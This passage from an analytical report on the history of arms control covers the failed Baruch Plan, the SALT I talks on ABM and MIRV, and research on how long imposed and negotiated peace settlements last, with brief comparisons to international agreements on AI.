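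| Penalties | None specified | Fixed in the treaty, severe and as immediate as possible | Each country punishes violations under its own laws |
| Security Council veto | No change proposed | No veto to protect violators | Veto remains |
| Order of concessions | Survey of raw materials first; date for ending American bomb production left open | Control system takes effect before the United States gives up its bombs | Countries destroy all bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect |

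Baruch's changes to ownership are the hardest to determine. Zaidi and Dafoe read his plan as leaving mining and refining to private industry, under inspection or licence. In the speech, Baruch wanted the authority to bring raw materials "under its dominion" but let the details depend on local geology and economics.

The two plans differed more clearly on penalties. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants avoided the subject because they did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history. Baruch wanted punishment that no great power could block. He argued that if a government seized one of the authority's plants, it might build a bomb within 12 months, leaving little time for debate.

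Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the quarrel over the veto was pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could fight it without the Security Council's permission, and if they were unwilling to fight, a vote would not help. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace made the same criticism in public. But Baruch had told the American public that removing the veto was essential, so he had little room to compromise.

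### Who would disarm last

The order of concessions was a more serious obstacle. Under the Acheson-Lilienthal report, the United States would begin by disclosing some theoretical knowledge. Acheson's committee estimated that this might cut a year from the five a well-equipped rival would need to build a bomb. The Soviet Union would have to let foreign geologists survey its uranium early on. The United States would hand over technical know-how when the authority was ready to run plants, and information about building the bomb only in the last stage. The United States could keep making bombs in the meantime.

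Barnard and colleagues assured American readers that if the plan broke down at any time during the transition, the United States would still be in "a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". This gave Americans a good reason to accept the plan and Stalin an equally good reason to reject it. The consultants left the full timetable to negotiation because they thought a wide range of schedules would work. Baruch hardened the American position by saying that the United States would stop making bombs only when controls and penalties were in operation.

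Wallace thought this was unfair because the Soviet Union had only "two cards", American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium. Washington was asking it to give up both before deciding whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because the United States could stop partway through, after learning Soviet secrets and giving up little.

Gromyko's plan had the opposite fault, because the United States would have had to destroy its bombs within three months, before anyone had shown that inspection worked. Even then, American scientists would have known how to build new bombs, so the Soviet Union would still have been behind. Each government wanted the other to take the larger risk first, and neither could offer the other convincing protection if the process stopped halfway.

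### The vote

The Soviet government followed the talks closely. In *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, examines Stalin's correspondence with Molotov. In October 1946 a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation complained that the Soviet Union was conducting a "passive defense" and seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November Molotov proposed adding permanent international inspection to the Soviet position, and Stalin approved. But the inspectors would work within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

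The UN Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's proposals on 31 December 1946, with ten members in favour (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). The Soviet Union, whose consent the Americans most needed, abstained, as did its ally Poland. The Security Council could not adopt the plan over a Soviet veto, and in March 1947 it only asked for another report. The United States and the Soviet Union had both continued their atomic programmes throughout the negotiations.

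### Why the monopoly bought so little

The United States had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 100 in 1949, according to figures that Zaidi and Dafoe cite. Franck and colleagues had estimated that a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT, about the power of the Nagasaki bomb, could destroy three square miles of a city, so 20 of them could destroy 60 square miles. The scientists thought that crippling the United States would mean destroying about 500 square miles of carefully chosen targets, which would take some 170 bombs at that rate. They considered the Soviet Union less vulnerable because its population and industry were more spread out. In 1947 the United States could have killed enormous numbers of people with its bombs, but it could not have been sure of disabling the Soviet state.

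American officials were also reluctant to trade the bomb away because they relied on it to deter a Soviet invasion of western Europe. They had reduced their army after the war and did not think it could defend the region. The bomb may have deterred an invasion, though nobody knows whether Stalin would have invaded without it. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, argued that the United States could give up the bomb only once someone had found an enforceable way to outlaw war.

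The monopoly could worsen what the Soviet Union could expect without a deal only if Stalin thought Washington would use it against him. Otherwise, refusing Baruch's terms meant living with American superiority for a few years and then having his own bomb. Accepting them meant giving up that bomb, admitting foreign surveyors and waiting for the United States to disarm. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and he thought he could catch up or rely on larger conventional forces. He didn't seem to fear the bomb's destructive power or an arms race.

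He had good reasons for confidence. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, sent requests for specific information to Soviet intelligence and assessed what Klaus Fuchs and other spies supplied, according to the Wilson Center. The American government also helped by accident when it published the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of how the Manhattan Project had built the bomb, in August 1945. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in Russian. Groves had supported publication to justify the project's cost and to mark the limits of what officials could reveal, and he wrongly believed that the report would be of little use to the Soviets.

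Many Americans expected their monopoly to last much longer than it did. As late as 1948 Groves wrote that comparing Soviet with American industry was "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". He believed that Soviet uranium was of poor quality and that extracting it quickly would require a revolution in technique. Others expected the United States to stay ahead by building better bombs. These Americans therefore highly valued a lead that Stalin expected to disappear. A larger or more secure stockpile might have shaken Stalin's confidence, but it would also have made American officials more confident that they could do without a deal.

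The Soviet Union could also gain a great deal of security without matching the American arsenal, which made it easier to reject a deal and wait. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can retaliate after an attack. They see no obvious point at which AI's strategic value would level off in the same way. If there is none, a country that fell behind in AI might have less reason to reject a deal and wait, but it would also have more reason to fear the leader.

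### Calls to use the bomb as a threat

Some people wanted the United States to act while it still had the monopoly. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later became a leading campaigner for nuclear disarmament, argued in 1946 that the West should press the Soviet Union to join an international government, even at the risk of war. He expected Stalin to give in. By 1948 he accepted that in a war Soviet troops might first overrun western Europe, with terrible destruction, but he wrote privately that it would still be worth fighting. Groves wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat.

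In Powell's terms, the United States was the declining side. Its advantage over the Soviet Union would shrink sharply once Stalin had a bomb, which gave Washington a reason to fight early. But another world war would have been so destructive that peace could be preferable even after a large shift in power. Officials who thought the monopoly would last for many years also saw no need to act quickly. Those who expected it to end soon, such as Stimson and Bush, mostly concluded that Washington should seek an agreement.

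An ultimatum would also have had practical problems. The United States had few bombs and could not have stopped a Soviet advance in Europe. It knew too little about the Soviet atomic program to be confident of destroying it, and the first Soviet test, in 1949, surprised most American intelligence and military planners. Even if Stalin had given way, inspectors would still have had to spend years searching an enormous and hostile country for hidden mines and factories. Each time the Soviets obstructed them, Washington would have had to decide again whether to start a war.

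American politics was a further restraint. Barnard and colleagues thought that the country's institutions and its historical reluctance to start wars would put it at a disadvantage in surprise attacks. That reluctance also made a threat to start a war less believable. Baruch came closest to official coercion when he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations, but this applied to countries that had joined the treaty, and he did not threaten to attack the Soviet Union for refusing to sign.

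### Whether an earlier offer could have worked

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of international control "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Better diplomacy probably would not have prevented it. The United States needed extensive access to Soviet territory to be sure that nobody was building bombs there, and Stalin saw foreign inspectors as a danger to his state. The two governments were also quarrelling over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb. Holloway cautions that Stalin's close attention to the negotiations does not show that he wanted an agreement. He wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly, and presenting a reasonable alternative to Baruch's plan helped him do that.

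Other historians put more weight on Roosevelt's and Truman's choices. Martin Sherwin, who wrote about Bohr's campaign, argued that keeping the project secret from Stalin during the war hurt the chances of controlling atomic weapons afterwards. The timing of the Soviet programme gives this view some support. Stalin ordered a crash programme only after Hiroshima, so an offer in 1944 or early 1945 would have reached him before that decision. Stimson's approach would have come after it, but before the spy scandal and the Iran crisis of early 1946, and nine months before Baruch's speech.

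Soviet espionage weakens the case for an early offer. Spies had already told Moscow about the project, so an announcement by Roosevelt would have revealed less than Bohr supposed and might have earned little gratitude. But Stalin also knew that his allies were hiding the bomb from him, and telling him would at least have removed that reason for suspicion. Historians disagree about how much the discovery of Soviet spying affected American policy.

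We still have less evidence about Stalin's intentions than about Truman's, but the available evidence makes it unlikely that either Bohr or Stimson could have prevented a Soviet bomb. Stimson's proposal might still have been worth trying, because failure would not necessarily have harmed the United States much. Acheson's committee thought that disclosing the information needed for talks might bring a Soviet bomb forward by a year at most. Halting American production would have been a larger sacrifice, but Stimson made that conditional on Soviet agreement.

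An offer in 1944 would have been harder to make than it now appears. Nobody had yet tested a bomb, and Roosevelt and Churchill were being asked to share a wartime secret in order to control a weapon that might not work. The test in July 1945 removed that doubt, but by then the United States was three weeks from using the bomb and Stalin was about to decide to build one.

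## Two weapons in the SALT talks, 1969 to 1972

Twenty years after its first atomic test, the Soviet Union had almost caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, and each country could destroy the other even after a surprise attack. The two countries opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in Helsinki in November 1969. In May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow, together known as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty banned almost all defences against ballistic missiles. The Interim Agreement capped the number of missile launchers for five years but let both countries put more warheads on each missile.

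### A shield and a way through it

An anti-ballistic missile shoots down incoming warheads with the help of large radars. Such a defence could make war more likely, because each superpower relied on the threat of retaliation to deter an attack. A country with a good enough defence might strike first, then shoot down the missiles its weakened enemy launched in return.

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several warheads and sends each to a different target. According to *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016), a history based on American archives, President Lyndon Johnson authorised the American programme in January 1965, partly as insurance against Soviet ABMs. If a site has 100 interceptors and each stops one warhead, 34 missiles with three warheads each are enough to get through.

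MIRVs also threaten missiles in their silos. Suppose each country has N missiles with m warheads each, and an attacker must aim k warheads at a silo to be sure of destroying it. The number of missiles it needs to destroy all the enemy's missiles is

kN / m

Suppose, for illustration, that each country has 1,000 missiles (N) and needs two warheads (k) to destroy one enemy missile. With one warhead per missile, an attacker would need 2,000 missiles, twice as many as it has. With three, it would need only 667 and keep 333 in reserve, so each country would have a reason to fire first in a crisis.

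The table shows where the two countries stood as the talks began. The ABM figures come from *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, a secret State Department memorandum from March 1970.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ABM | No working site; plans for 879 launchers by the end of 1977 | 64 launchers around Moscow, almost complete; no other sites under construction |
| MIRV | First test in August 1968; testing complete by summer 1970 | No tests until 1973 |
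| Land-based long-range missiles | 1,054, with no more planned | Growing quickly |

### Trading away Safeguard

Nixon announced an ABM system called Safeguard in March 1969. He planned 12 sites, starting with two that would protect missile silos in North Dakota and Montana. Burr (2001) reports in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* that Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, also saw Safeguard as something to trade for limits on Soviet missiles.

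Safeguard first had to get through the Senate, where many members doubted that it would work or feared that it would speed up the arms race. On 6 August 1969, senators split 50–50 on an amendment that would have ended Safeguard but allowed research on other ABM systems. A tie was enough to defeat the amendment, but Time's *Moving Ahead, Nixon Style* notes that Vice President Spiro Agnew also voted against it. Voteview's *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 55* (1969) records that a second attempt to block deployment failed 49–51 the same day. A year later, senators voted 52–47 to keep $322 million for additional sites.

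In April 1970 the American delegation proposed that each country defend only its capital. Burr thinks Nixon and Kissinger may have expected a refusal, which would have helped them ask Congress for more sites. But the Soviet delegation quickly showed interest. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird worried that the news would leak and weaken support for Safeguard in Congress.

The proposal suited the Soviet Union, which already had a site, better than the United States, where Congress had little interest in paying for one. In January 1971 Kissinger therefore suggested instead that the Soviet Union keep its Moscow defences while the United States built three sites to protect missiles, although he admitted privately that he had "no military rationale" for them. When the chief Soviet negotiator asked about a complete ban that July, Nixon declined to pursue it.

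The Soviet Union wanted to settle ABM first and offensive missiles later. It made a formal proposal along these lines in December 1970, according to the University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*. Kissinger refused because the Soviet Union was still building missiles rapidly, and an ABM agreement would have left him little to trade for a halt. In April 1971 Moscow agreed to discuss offensive limits before the ABM agreement was complete.

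The Interim Agreement allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 land-based missiles and the United States 1,054, and critics thought Nixon had given away American superiority. However, the United States had no plans to build more of them, while Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) puts the Soviet build-up at 200 to 300 land- and submarine-based missiles a year. Like Hughes in 1921, Nixon gave up a programme that Congress was reluctant to fund and got limits on programmes that rivals were pursuing.

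Safeguard probably did more to secure the limits on offensive missiles than to secure the limits on ABM. The Soviet Union had its own reasons to want an ABM treaty, including the cost of a race in defences. The CIA reported in August 1970 that the Soviets had scaled back their plans for Moscow's ABM defences, probably because a determined attack could overwhelm the system. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, told Nixon in early 1969 that having an ABM programme would make little difference to the talks, according to the State Department's *Minutes of National Security Council Meeting*.

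The ABM Treaty allowed each country two ABM sites, one near its capital and one at a missile field. Defense Department historians give the limit as 100 interceptors per site. The treaty also banned nationwide defences and any development of ABM systems based at sea, in the air or in space.

The ABM Treaty also restricted radars, which made cheating easier to spot. A country could hide interceptors or deploy them quickly, but they would do little without large radars that took years to build. In 1974 the two governments cut the allowance to one site each. The Soviet Union kept Moscow, and the United States kept its North Dakota site, which Congress soon closed.

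### Two offers on MIRV that did not meet

Smith wanted to ban MIRVs along with ABMs. In the spring of 1969 he proposed that both countries "stop where we are", with no more missile launchers, no ABMs and no MIRV tests. At a meeting that July he warned that leaving some weapons unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels", according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting*.

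Nixon forbade him to offer this plan to the Soviet Union. Kieninger quotes Nixon telling Kissinger in October that MIRV was the only issue "we really want to hold the line on". Nixon and Kissinger had no new missile programmes to match the Soviet build-up, but MIRVs let them put more warheads on the missiles they already had.

But many members of Congress wanted a ban, and the Senate voted 72–6 for a resolution calling for an immediate halt to deployment of new strategic weapons. In April 1970 the American delegation therefore proposed to ban MIRV testing and deployment, but not production, and demanded on-site inspections. The Soviet delegation countered with a ban on production and deployment, but not testing, and with no on-site inspections.

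Each offer would have left the other country at a disadvantage. Under the American plan, the United States could have kept making and storing MIRVs, which it had almost finished testing, while the Soviet Union could never have tested them. The Soviet plan would have let Soviet engineers catch up while the United States kept its MIRVs out of service. It would also have required the Americans to trust that no Soviet factory was making the weapons.

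*Special SALT BriefNotes*, an American briefing note from May 1972, blames Moscow for the failure. It claims that the United States wanted to ban testing and deployment, "the most verifiable activities", while the Soviet Union wanted to ban production and deployment, which were "essentially unverifiable". The note therefore describes deployment as both verifiable and unverifiable, which undermines its argument.

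Other evidence suggests that the White House wanted a refusal. Kissinger later wrote that the offer would give Washington "the positive public posture of having favored comprehensive limitations." Arms Control Wonk notes that the White House also demanded inspections of anti-aircraft missiles and the dismantling of early-warning radars. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, recalled Kissinger joking that Moscow was very smart to suggest banning something that only the United States had.

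The demand for inspections was easy to make because Moscow had resisted intrusive inspection since the Baruch Plan. At the July 1969 meeting, Smith asked how many American warhead secrets Soviet inspectors would see. John McCloy, a veteran of earlier disarmament talks, recalled that officials had once studied inspections on American soil and found themselves reluctant to allow them. They did not have to decide because the Soviets had refused inspections.

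A presidential advisory committee suggested combining the two plans by adding a flight-test ban to the Soviet proposal to ban production and deployment. In its report, which the National Security Archive has published, the committee noted that the United States had never offered a test ban without on-site inspections.

### What outsiders could see

A flight-test ban was worth seeking because other countries could detect MIRV tests. A test missile flies for thousands of kilometres and releases several objects on different paths, which foreign radars can track. Once a missile is in its silo, satellites can photograph the lid but can't count the warheads underneath.

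The State Department concluded in March 1970 that only highly intrusive random inspections could verify a ban on deployment alone. A ban on flight tests could largely prevent deployment without such inspections, because no military would want to rely on a complicated weapon it had never flown. To prevent disguised tests, the department wanted to ban test flights of any missile with multiple warheads and allow other test flights only on agreed ranges, with advance notice.

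A test ban works only before a country has finished testing. The United States had carried out seven flight tests of land-based MIRVed missiles by June 1969 and planned 21 more over the next year. A moratorium that summer would have interrupted the programme. By March 1970, the State Department believed that the United States could deploy MIRVs with confidence without further tests. A ban could then no longer assure Moscow that American missiles each carried only one warhead. Similarly, a limit on training AI models gives little assurance about models that developers have already trained.

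In the spring of 1973, before Soviet testing began, Kissinger told Nixon in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* that a total freeze would be "verifiable with high confidence". The United States could still check from outside that Soviet missiles complied with a ban, but the Soviet Union couldn't do the same for American missiles. To be equal, a ban had to start before either country completed its tests.

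Potter (1977) called the idea that the opportunity had passed for good one of the "more persistent myths" about SALT. Negotiators found a partial solution in the SALT II treaty of 1979, which counted every missile of a type that had flown with MIRVs as a MIRVed missile. That rule could support a numerical limit, but a country that had already deployed MIRVs would have to remove all missiles of that type to comply with a ban.

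### The Soviet Union catches up

The United States finished testing MIRVs in the summer of 1970 and then deployed them on land and at sea. Before MIRV, its 1,710 land- and submarine-based missiles could hit at most 1,710 separate targets. In June 1972 Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, estimated that MIRVs had brought the American total to about 5,900 warheads, compared with 3,700 for the Soviet Union. He was defending SALT I in a letter to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, so he had a reason to stress the American advantage.

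The Soviet Union tested MIRVs in the summer of 1973 and began deploying them in 1974. Kieninger reports that it then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. Some American intelligence projections were as high as 14,000 warheads by the mid-1980s, though adding 500 a year would have produced only about 5,500 by 1985. Even the slower growth was a serious problem for the United States, because Soviet missiles were larger than American ones and could each carry more warheads. Smith's agency had warned in 1969 that 400 of the largest Soviet missiles might eventually carry 3,200 accurate warheads, or about three for every American land-based missile.

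In 1973 Kissinger wanted the MIRV limits he had helped to prevent, because he feared that unrestricted MIRVs would make it "a first strike world again". Nixon approved a plan under which the United States would stop at 350 MIRVed land-based missiles and the Soviet Union would have none. Both countries could still put MIRVs on submarines, and the Soviet Union could keep its larger number of missiles. Brezhnev flatly rejected the plan in May. Three months later Kissinger privately described the American position as "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward".

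The terms became less favourable to the United States as its lead shrank. In Time's *The Detente Dilemma*, Kissinger recalled that in March 1974 Brezhnev offered limits of 1,100 MIRVed missiles for the United States and 1,000 for the Soviet Union. (Kieninger writes that Brezhnev insisted on equal limits.) Kissinger thought an advantage of 100 was too small and asked for more. In November Brezhnev and Nixon's successor, Gerald Ford, provisionally agreed on 1,320 each. By 1983 the Soviet Union had more than 1,000 MIRVed missiles, a number Kissinger had considered too high in 1974.

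In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". He told the Senate in 1979 that both countries would have been better off if they could have avoided developing MIRVs. But as Arms Control Wonk points out, he had already explained the danger to American missiles to Nixon in a July 1970 memorandum. He understood the danger but put more weight on the immediate advantage.

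The United States had MIRVs in service for several years before the Soviet Union did. It spent most of that time deploying them. By the time it tried to trade its lead for Soviet restraint, the Soviet Union was about to begin testing its own.

### Whether Moscow would have agreed

Even a sincere American offer might have failed. The Soviet Union had rejected a freeze on strategic weapons in 1964, when it was far behind, and its 1970 proposal on MIRV protected its freedom to test. Also in 1970, the State Department warned that Moscow might refuse a ban that would keep it from catching up. Brezhnev's rejection in 1973 fits this pattern, although the plan he rejected was much more one-sided than Smith's.

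In mid-1969 the United States had not yet finished testing MIRVs, so an equal ban then would have left the Soviet Union less far behind than a later one. Smith's plan would also have stopped American ABMs, which worried Moscow, and he thought an end to MIRV tests was the only thing the Soviet Union might accept in return for halting its missile build-up. Smith also heard reports that Soviet officials thought the two countries could agree on a test ban quickly, but he dismissed these as probably "irresponsible chit-chat". Nixon never let Smith propose the ban to Moscow, so nobody knows how it would have responded.

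Parity in missile launchers helps explain why SALT happened when it did. At a summit in 1967, Premier Alexei Kosygin avoided Johnson's attempts to start talks. Kieninger argues that Soviet leaders wanted to negotiate only after they had caught up. They were willing to talk by the summer of 1968, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed the talks by more than a year. Raymond Garthoff, a senior member of the later SALT delegation, believed that without the invasion Johnson would have been prepared to propose a ban on both ABM and MIRV. The United States first tested MIRV that August, so talks that autumn could have begun before either country had done most of its testing.

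The same negotiators limited ABM and left MIRV free, which parity in launchers can't explain. Neither country had a large working defence, and both doubted that one would be worth the cost. In MIRV, the United States had a clear lead and the White House wanted to use it. ABM was also easier to verify after deployment, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the lead alone mattered. But the United States had its lead before verification became a problem. The president's science advisers and McCloy's committee believed that the United States could monitor a MIRV ban without inspectors, and Nixon still refused to offer one on those terms.

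### The end of the ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years. In the 1980s President Reagan wanted to build defences in space and adopted a looser interpretation of the treaty that would have allowed more testing. The Clinton administration restored the stricter one.

President George W. Bush wanted a national defence against missiles from countries such as Iraq and North Korea, but the ABM Treaty prohibited one. Burr reported in November 2001 that Russia still saw the treaty as a source of stability and was not interested in a joint withdrawal. On 13 December Bush gave the required six months' notice, and the United States left the treaty on 13 June 2002. The next day Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles but had never taken effect.

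## How long imposed and negotiated peace settlements last

The Washington Naval Treaty lasted almost 15 years and the ABM Treaty 30, but two treaties are too few to show whether terms dictated by a stronger country last longer than negotiated ones. Political scientists have studied this question by measuring how long peace lasts after wars and smaller clashes. They distinguish imposed settlements, which the weaker side accepts because it can't resist, from negotiated settlements, in which both sides make concessions they could have refused.

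Imposed settlements usually last longer than negotiated ones in this research. This seems to favour gaining a lead before bargaining, but the winners could often dictate terms only because they had defeated their opponents, which a country that pulled ahead in AI would not have done.

### Dictated terms and later conflict

The largest of these studies, *Settlements, Outcomes, and the Recurrence of Conflict* (Quackenbush and Venteicher, 2008), covers 2,973 militarised disputes between pairs of countries from 1816 to 2001. A militarised dispute is any threat, display or use of force by one government against another, so most fell well short of war. The study measured how long peace lasted before the same two countries clashed again. Peace lasted longest after imposed settlements. Whether a dispute had ended in victory or stalemate made no significant difference once the study accounted for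 the type of settlement.

Quackenbush and Paul Senese had already proposed an explanation in *Sowing the Seeds of Conflict* (2003). After a compromise, both countries may still want more, so each has to deter the other, whereas an imposed settlement satisfies the winner and leaves only the loser to deter. As they expected, Senese and Quackenbush found that imposed settlements lasted longer. Their explanation assumes that the winner wants nothing further and stays strong enough to hold what it has.

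Civil wars show a similar pattern. Caplan and Hoeffler (2017), in *Why Peace Endures*, compared 205 periods of peace since 1990 and found that peace was more likely to break down after a negotiated settlement than after a military victory, though they caution that statistics explain little about why peace lasts. Barbara Walter, in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, found that negotiations always succeeded when an outside power agreed to enforce the terms and usually failed otherwise.

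Civil wars are a poor guide to rivalry between states, however, because rebels usually have to disband their army after a peace deal, and the government can then break its promises. States keep their armies and can punish violations themselves. *Civil War Termination* (2013) uses this difference to explain why rebels so often fight for all or nothing.

### What a written agreement adds

In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), Virginia Page Fortna asked whether the contents of a ceasefire agreement affect how long peace lasts. She studied 48 ceasefires in wars between states from 1946 to 1997, 21 of which ended in another war.

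Fortna gave each agreement a score from 0 to 10, with a point each for features such as a demilitarised zone or armed peacekeepers. In her statistical model, each extra point multiplies the risk of renewed war at any given time by

e^(−0.25) ≈ 0.78

Three extra points would therefore roughly halve the risk. The table shows her estimates from several versions of the model for particular features of the war and the agreement.

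| Feature | Risk of renewed war, compared with otherwise similar ceasefires |
|---|---|
| The war ended in a tie rather than a victory | 34 to 38 times as high |
| The war threatened one side's existence | 8 to 10 times as high |
| Full demilitarised zone, at least 2 km wide | About 90 percent lower |
| Joint commission to settle disputes | Close to zero |
| Explicit guarantee by an outside country | No failures |
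| Continuing outside mediation after the ceasefire | About 6 times as high |
| Formal rather than tacit or one-sided ceasefire | About half, but not statistically significant |
| Arms control | No clear effect |

Agreements with more specific wording also lasted longer, even when Fortna accounted for the other measures they contained. India and Pakistan stopped trying to gain small advantages along their ceasefire lines once the exact lines had been marked.

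On her estimates, a well-designed agreement could not fully make up for an indecisive war. A perfect score of 10 would cut the risk of renewed war by about 92 percent, but a tie raises it about 38-fold. A war that ended in a tie with the best possible agreement would therefore still be about three times as likely to resume as one that ended in victory with no agreement. This calculation extrapolates far from a small dataset, and many of the ceasefires come from the Arab–Israeli conflict.

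Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter (2008), in *Ensuring Peace*, later expanded Fortna's data to cover wars between 1914 and 2001 and found that the strength of an agreement had almost no effect on how long peace lasted. Individual measures such as demilitarised zones may still help, but the evidence that strong agreements in general do so is much weaker than Fortna's figures suggest.

### Whether the terms or the defeat kept the peace

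Countries usually impose a settlement after a decisive victory, and a badly beaten enemy may be unable to fight again whatever the terms. Imposed and negotiated settlements therefore follow different kinds of war, which researchers call a selection problem.

Suppose that fighting resumes after 10 percent of decisive wars and 50 percent of indecisive ones, regardless of the terms. If 90 percent of imposed settlements follow decisive wars but only 20 percent of negotiated ones do, then 14 percent of imposed settlements fail, compared with 42 percent of negotiated ones. Imposing terms would appear three times as safe, even though the terms had no effect on whether fighting resumed.

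Quackenbush and Venteicher tried to separate the effects of settlement type and outcome by including both in their analysis. They found that only the type of settlement affected how long peace lasted, whereas Fortna found that the outcome had a very large effect. Quackenbush and Venteicher studied disputes, most of which are small, while Fortna studied only wars. Victory may also keep the peace mainly by letting the winner dictate terms, in which case the outcome would seem to lose its effect once the analysis included the type of settlement. Neither result shows what would happen if a country dictated terms to a great power it had not beaten.

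Most of the ceasefires Fortna studied stopped the fighting but left the underlying dispute unsettled. Only three wars led to an explicit agreement on the dispute, and in another eight the winner settled it alone. None of these settlements had failed by the end of 1997, so all 21 failures came after wars that left the dispute unresolved.

Her evidence therefore gives no reason to think that imposed political settlements last longer than negotiated ones. One of the imposed settlements could not fail, because South Vietnam had ceased to exist. Another, between India and Pakistan in 1971, broke down in 1999.

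Selection can also make negotiated agreements look more effective than they are, because governments write strong agreements most easily when they already want peace. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, in Simmons and Steinberg's collection, make the same point about treaties in general. States often comply because they agreed to do little more than they would have done anyway.

### Pressure from outside

Suzanne Werner and Amy Yuen found in *Making and Keeping Peace* (2005) that ceasefires made under pressure from third parties were significantly more likely to fail. They argue that fighting teaches each side what it could gain by continuing, and that outside pressure can stop a war before either side has won or they agree on those gains. One side may then accept the terms only until the pressure eases.

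How long a ceasefire lasts seems to depend on the kind of outside pressure involved. Pechenkina (2020), in *Third-Party Pressure for Peace*, collected data on outside pressure in ceasefires from 1914 to 2001. Diplomatic pressure was associated with ceasefires that broke down, economic pressure had no long-run effect, and military pressure was associated with longer peace. Because outsiders may choose to intervene in particular kinds of war, she also compared similar ceasefires with and without pressure, and the results held.

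Fortna's findings on mediators and guarantors fit this pattern. A mediator can help two governments sign an agreement but has no power over them afterwards, whereas a guarantor promises to act if either breaks it. Mediators may also look less effective in the statistics than they are, because governments seek help with the hardest conflicts.

### Replacing the loser's government

Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter found that peace lasted longer when the winner of a war replaced the loser's government. The effect faded over time if the winner installed a puppet, but not if it installed a democracy. A new government may not share the aims that led to the war, so the winner has less need to deter it.

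Winners can't easily install a lasting democracy. According to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, imposing democracy works only where economic and social conditions already favour it. Weak or poor countries, which are the easiest to overthrow, are the least likely to become democratic, it says. Replacing a government also greatly increases the risk of civil war, according to a review essay from H-Diplo, a scholarly network. In the studies of peace between states, a settlement followed by civil war still counts as a success as long as the country doesn't fight its old enemy again.

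### Ikenberry's case for restraint

The political scientist G. John Ikenberry thinks the winner of a war can make a settlement last longer by limiting its own power. In *After Victory* (2001), he discusses what a state should do when a great war has left it much stronger than all the others. He recommends that it use its advantage, while it lasts, to build an order that will still serve it when it is weaker, rather than dominate the other states or withdraw from their affairs.

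Weaker states fear that the winner will exploit or abandon them. The winner can reassure them by joining institutions that restrict how it uses its power, give others a say in its decisions and are hard to leave. In return, the others accept its leadership and most of the rules it prefers. The winner gives up some immediate gains but needs fewer resources to make others obey.

Over time, governments and companies build their plans around the institutions, which makes the institutions harder to replace. The order can therefore outlast the power that created it. In a 1982 article that Simmons and Steinberg reprint, Robert Keohane made the related argument that governments would keep international arrangements going because these arrangements supply reliable information and make further agreements easier.

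A very powerful state has trouble convincing others that it will restrain itself. Ikenberry thinks democracies do better at this because foreigners can watch their politics and lobby their officials, and because their policies are hard to reverse suddenly. Kurt Taylor Gaubatz provides some support for this in his chapter in the same collection, where he found that military alliances between democracies lasted longer than others.

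But institutions may restrain a strong state less than they appear to. In another chapter, Steinberg writes that members of the world trade system have made nearly all their rules by consensus since 1959. Any member can block a new rule, yet the United States and the European Community dominated the results because others needed access to their markets.

In the Uruguay Round of trade talks, which ended in 1994, the United States and the European Community got other countries to accept new terms without breaking the consensus rule. The two joined the new World Trade Organization and withdrew from the old trade agreement. Rejecting the new terms then became too expensive for other countries, because they would have lost their guaranteed access to the two largest markets.

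### Three postwar settlements

Three famous settlements provide a rough test of both views. The table separates the terms from the winners' efforts to enforce them.

| | France, 1815 | Germany, 1919 | Japan, 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms | Borders of 1790; 700 million francs in reparations; restored monarchy | Loss of about 13 percent of its territory; army of at most 100,000; reparations of 132 billion gold marks under a 1921 schedule | Loss of its empire; complete disarmament; a new constitution, mainly the work of American officials |
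| Enforcement | Up to 150,000 foreign troops for three years; continuing alliance of the victors | Foreign troops in the Rhineland until 1930; no military response to major violations in 1935 and 1936 | Occupation until 1952; American bases ever since |
| Relations with the winners | Joined the other great powers' meetings in 1818 | Joined the League of Nations in 1926 and left in 1933 | Became an American ally with access to American markets |
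| Peace with the main victors | 38 years, until war with Russia | 20 years | More than 80 years |

The victors' first treaty with France, in May 1814, left it with its 1792 borders and demanded no reparations. Napoleon returned from exile within ten months and raised another army. After Waterloo the victors imposed harsher terms, but Britain's foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, resisted Prussian demands for more French territory. The occupying armies left two years early, once France had arranged to pay its reparations, and the victors then admitted France to their meetings. The 1815 settlement supports both views, because the victors had beaten France decisively, replaced its government and kept troops there, but also gave it a place in the new order.

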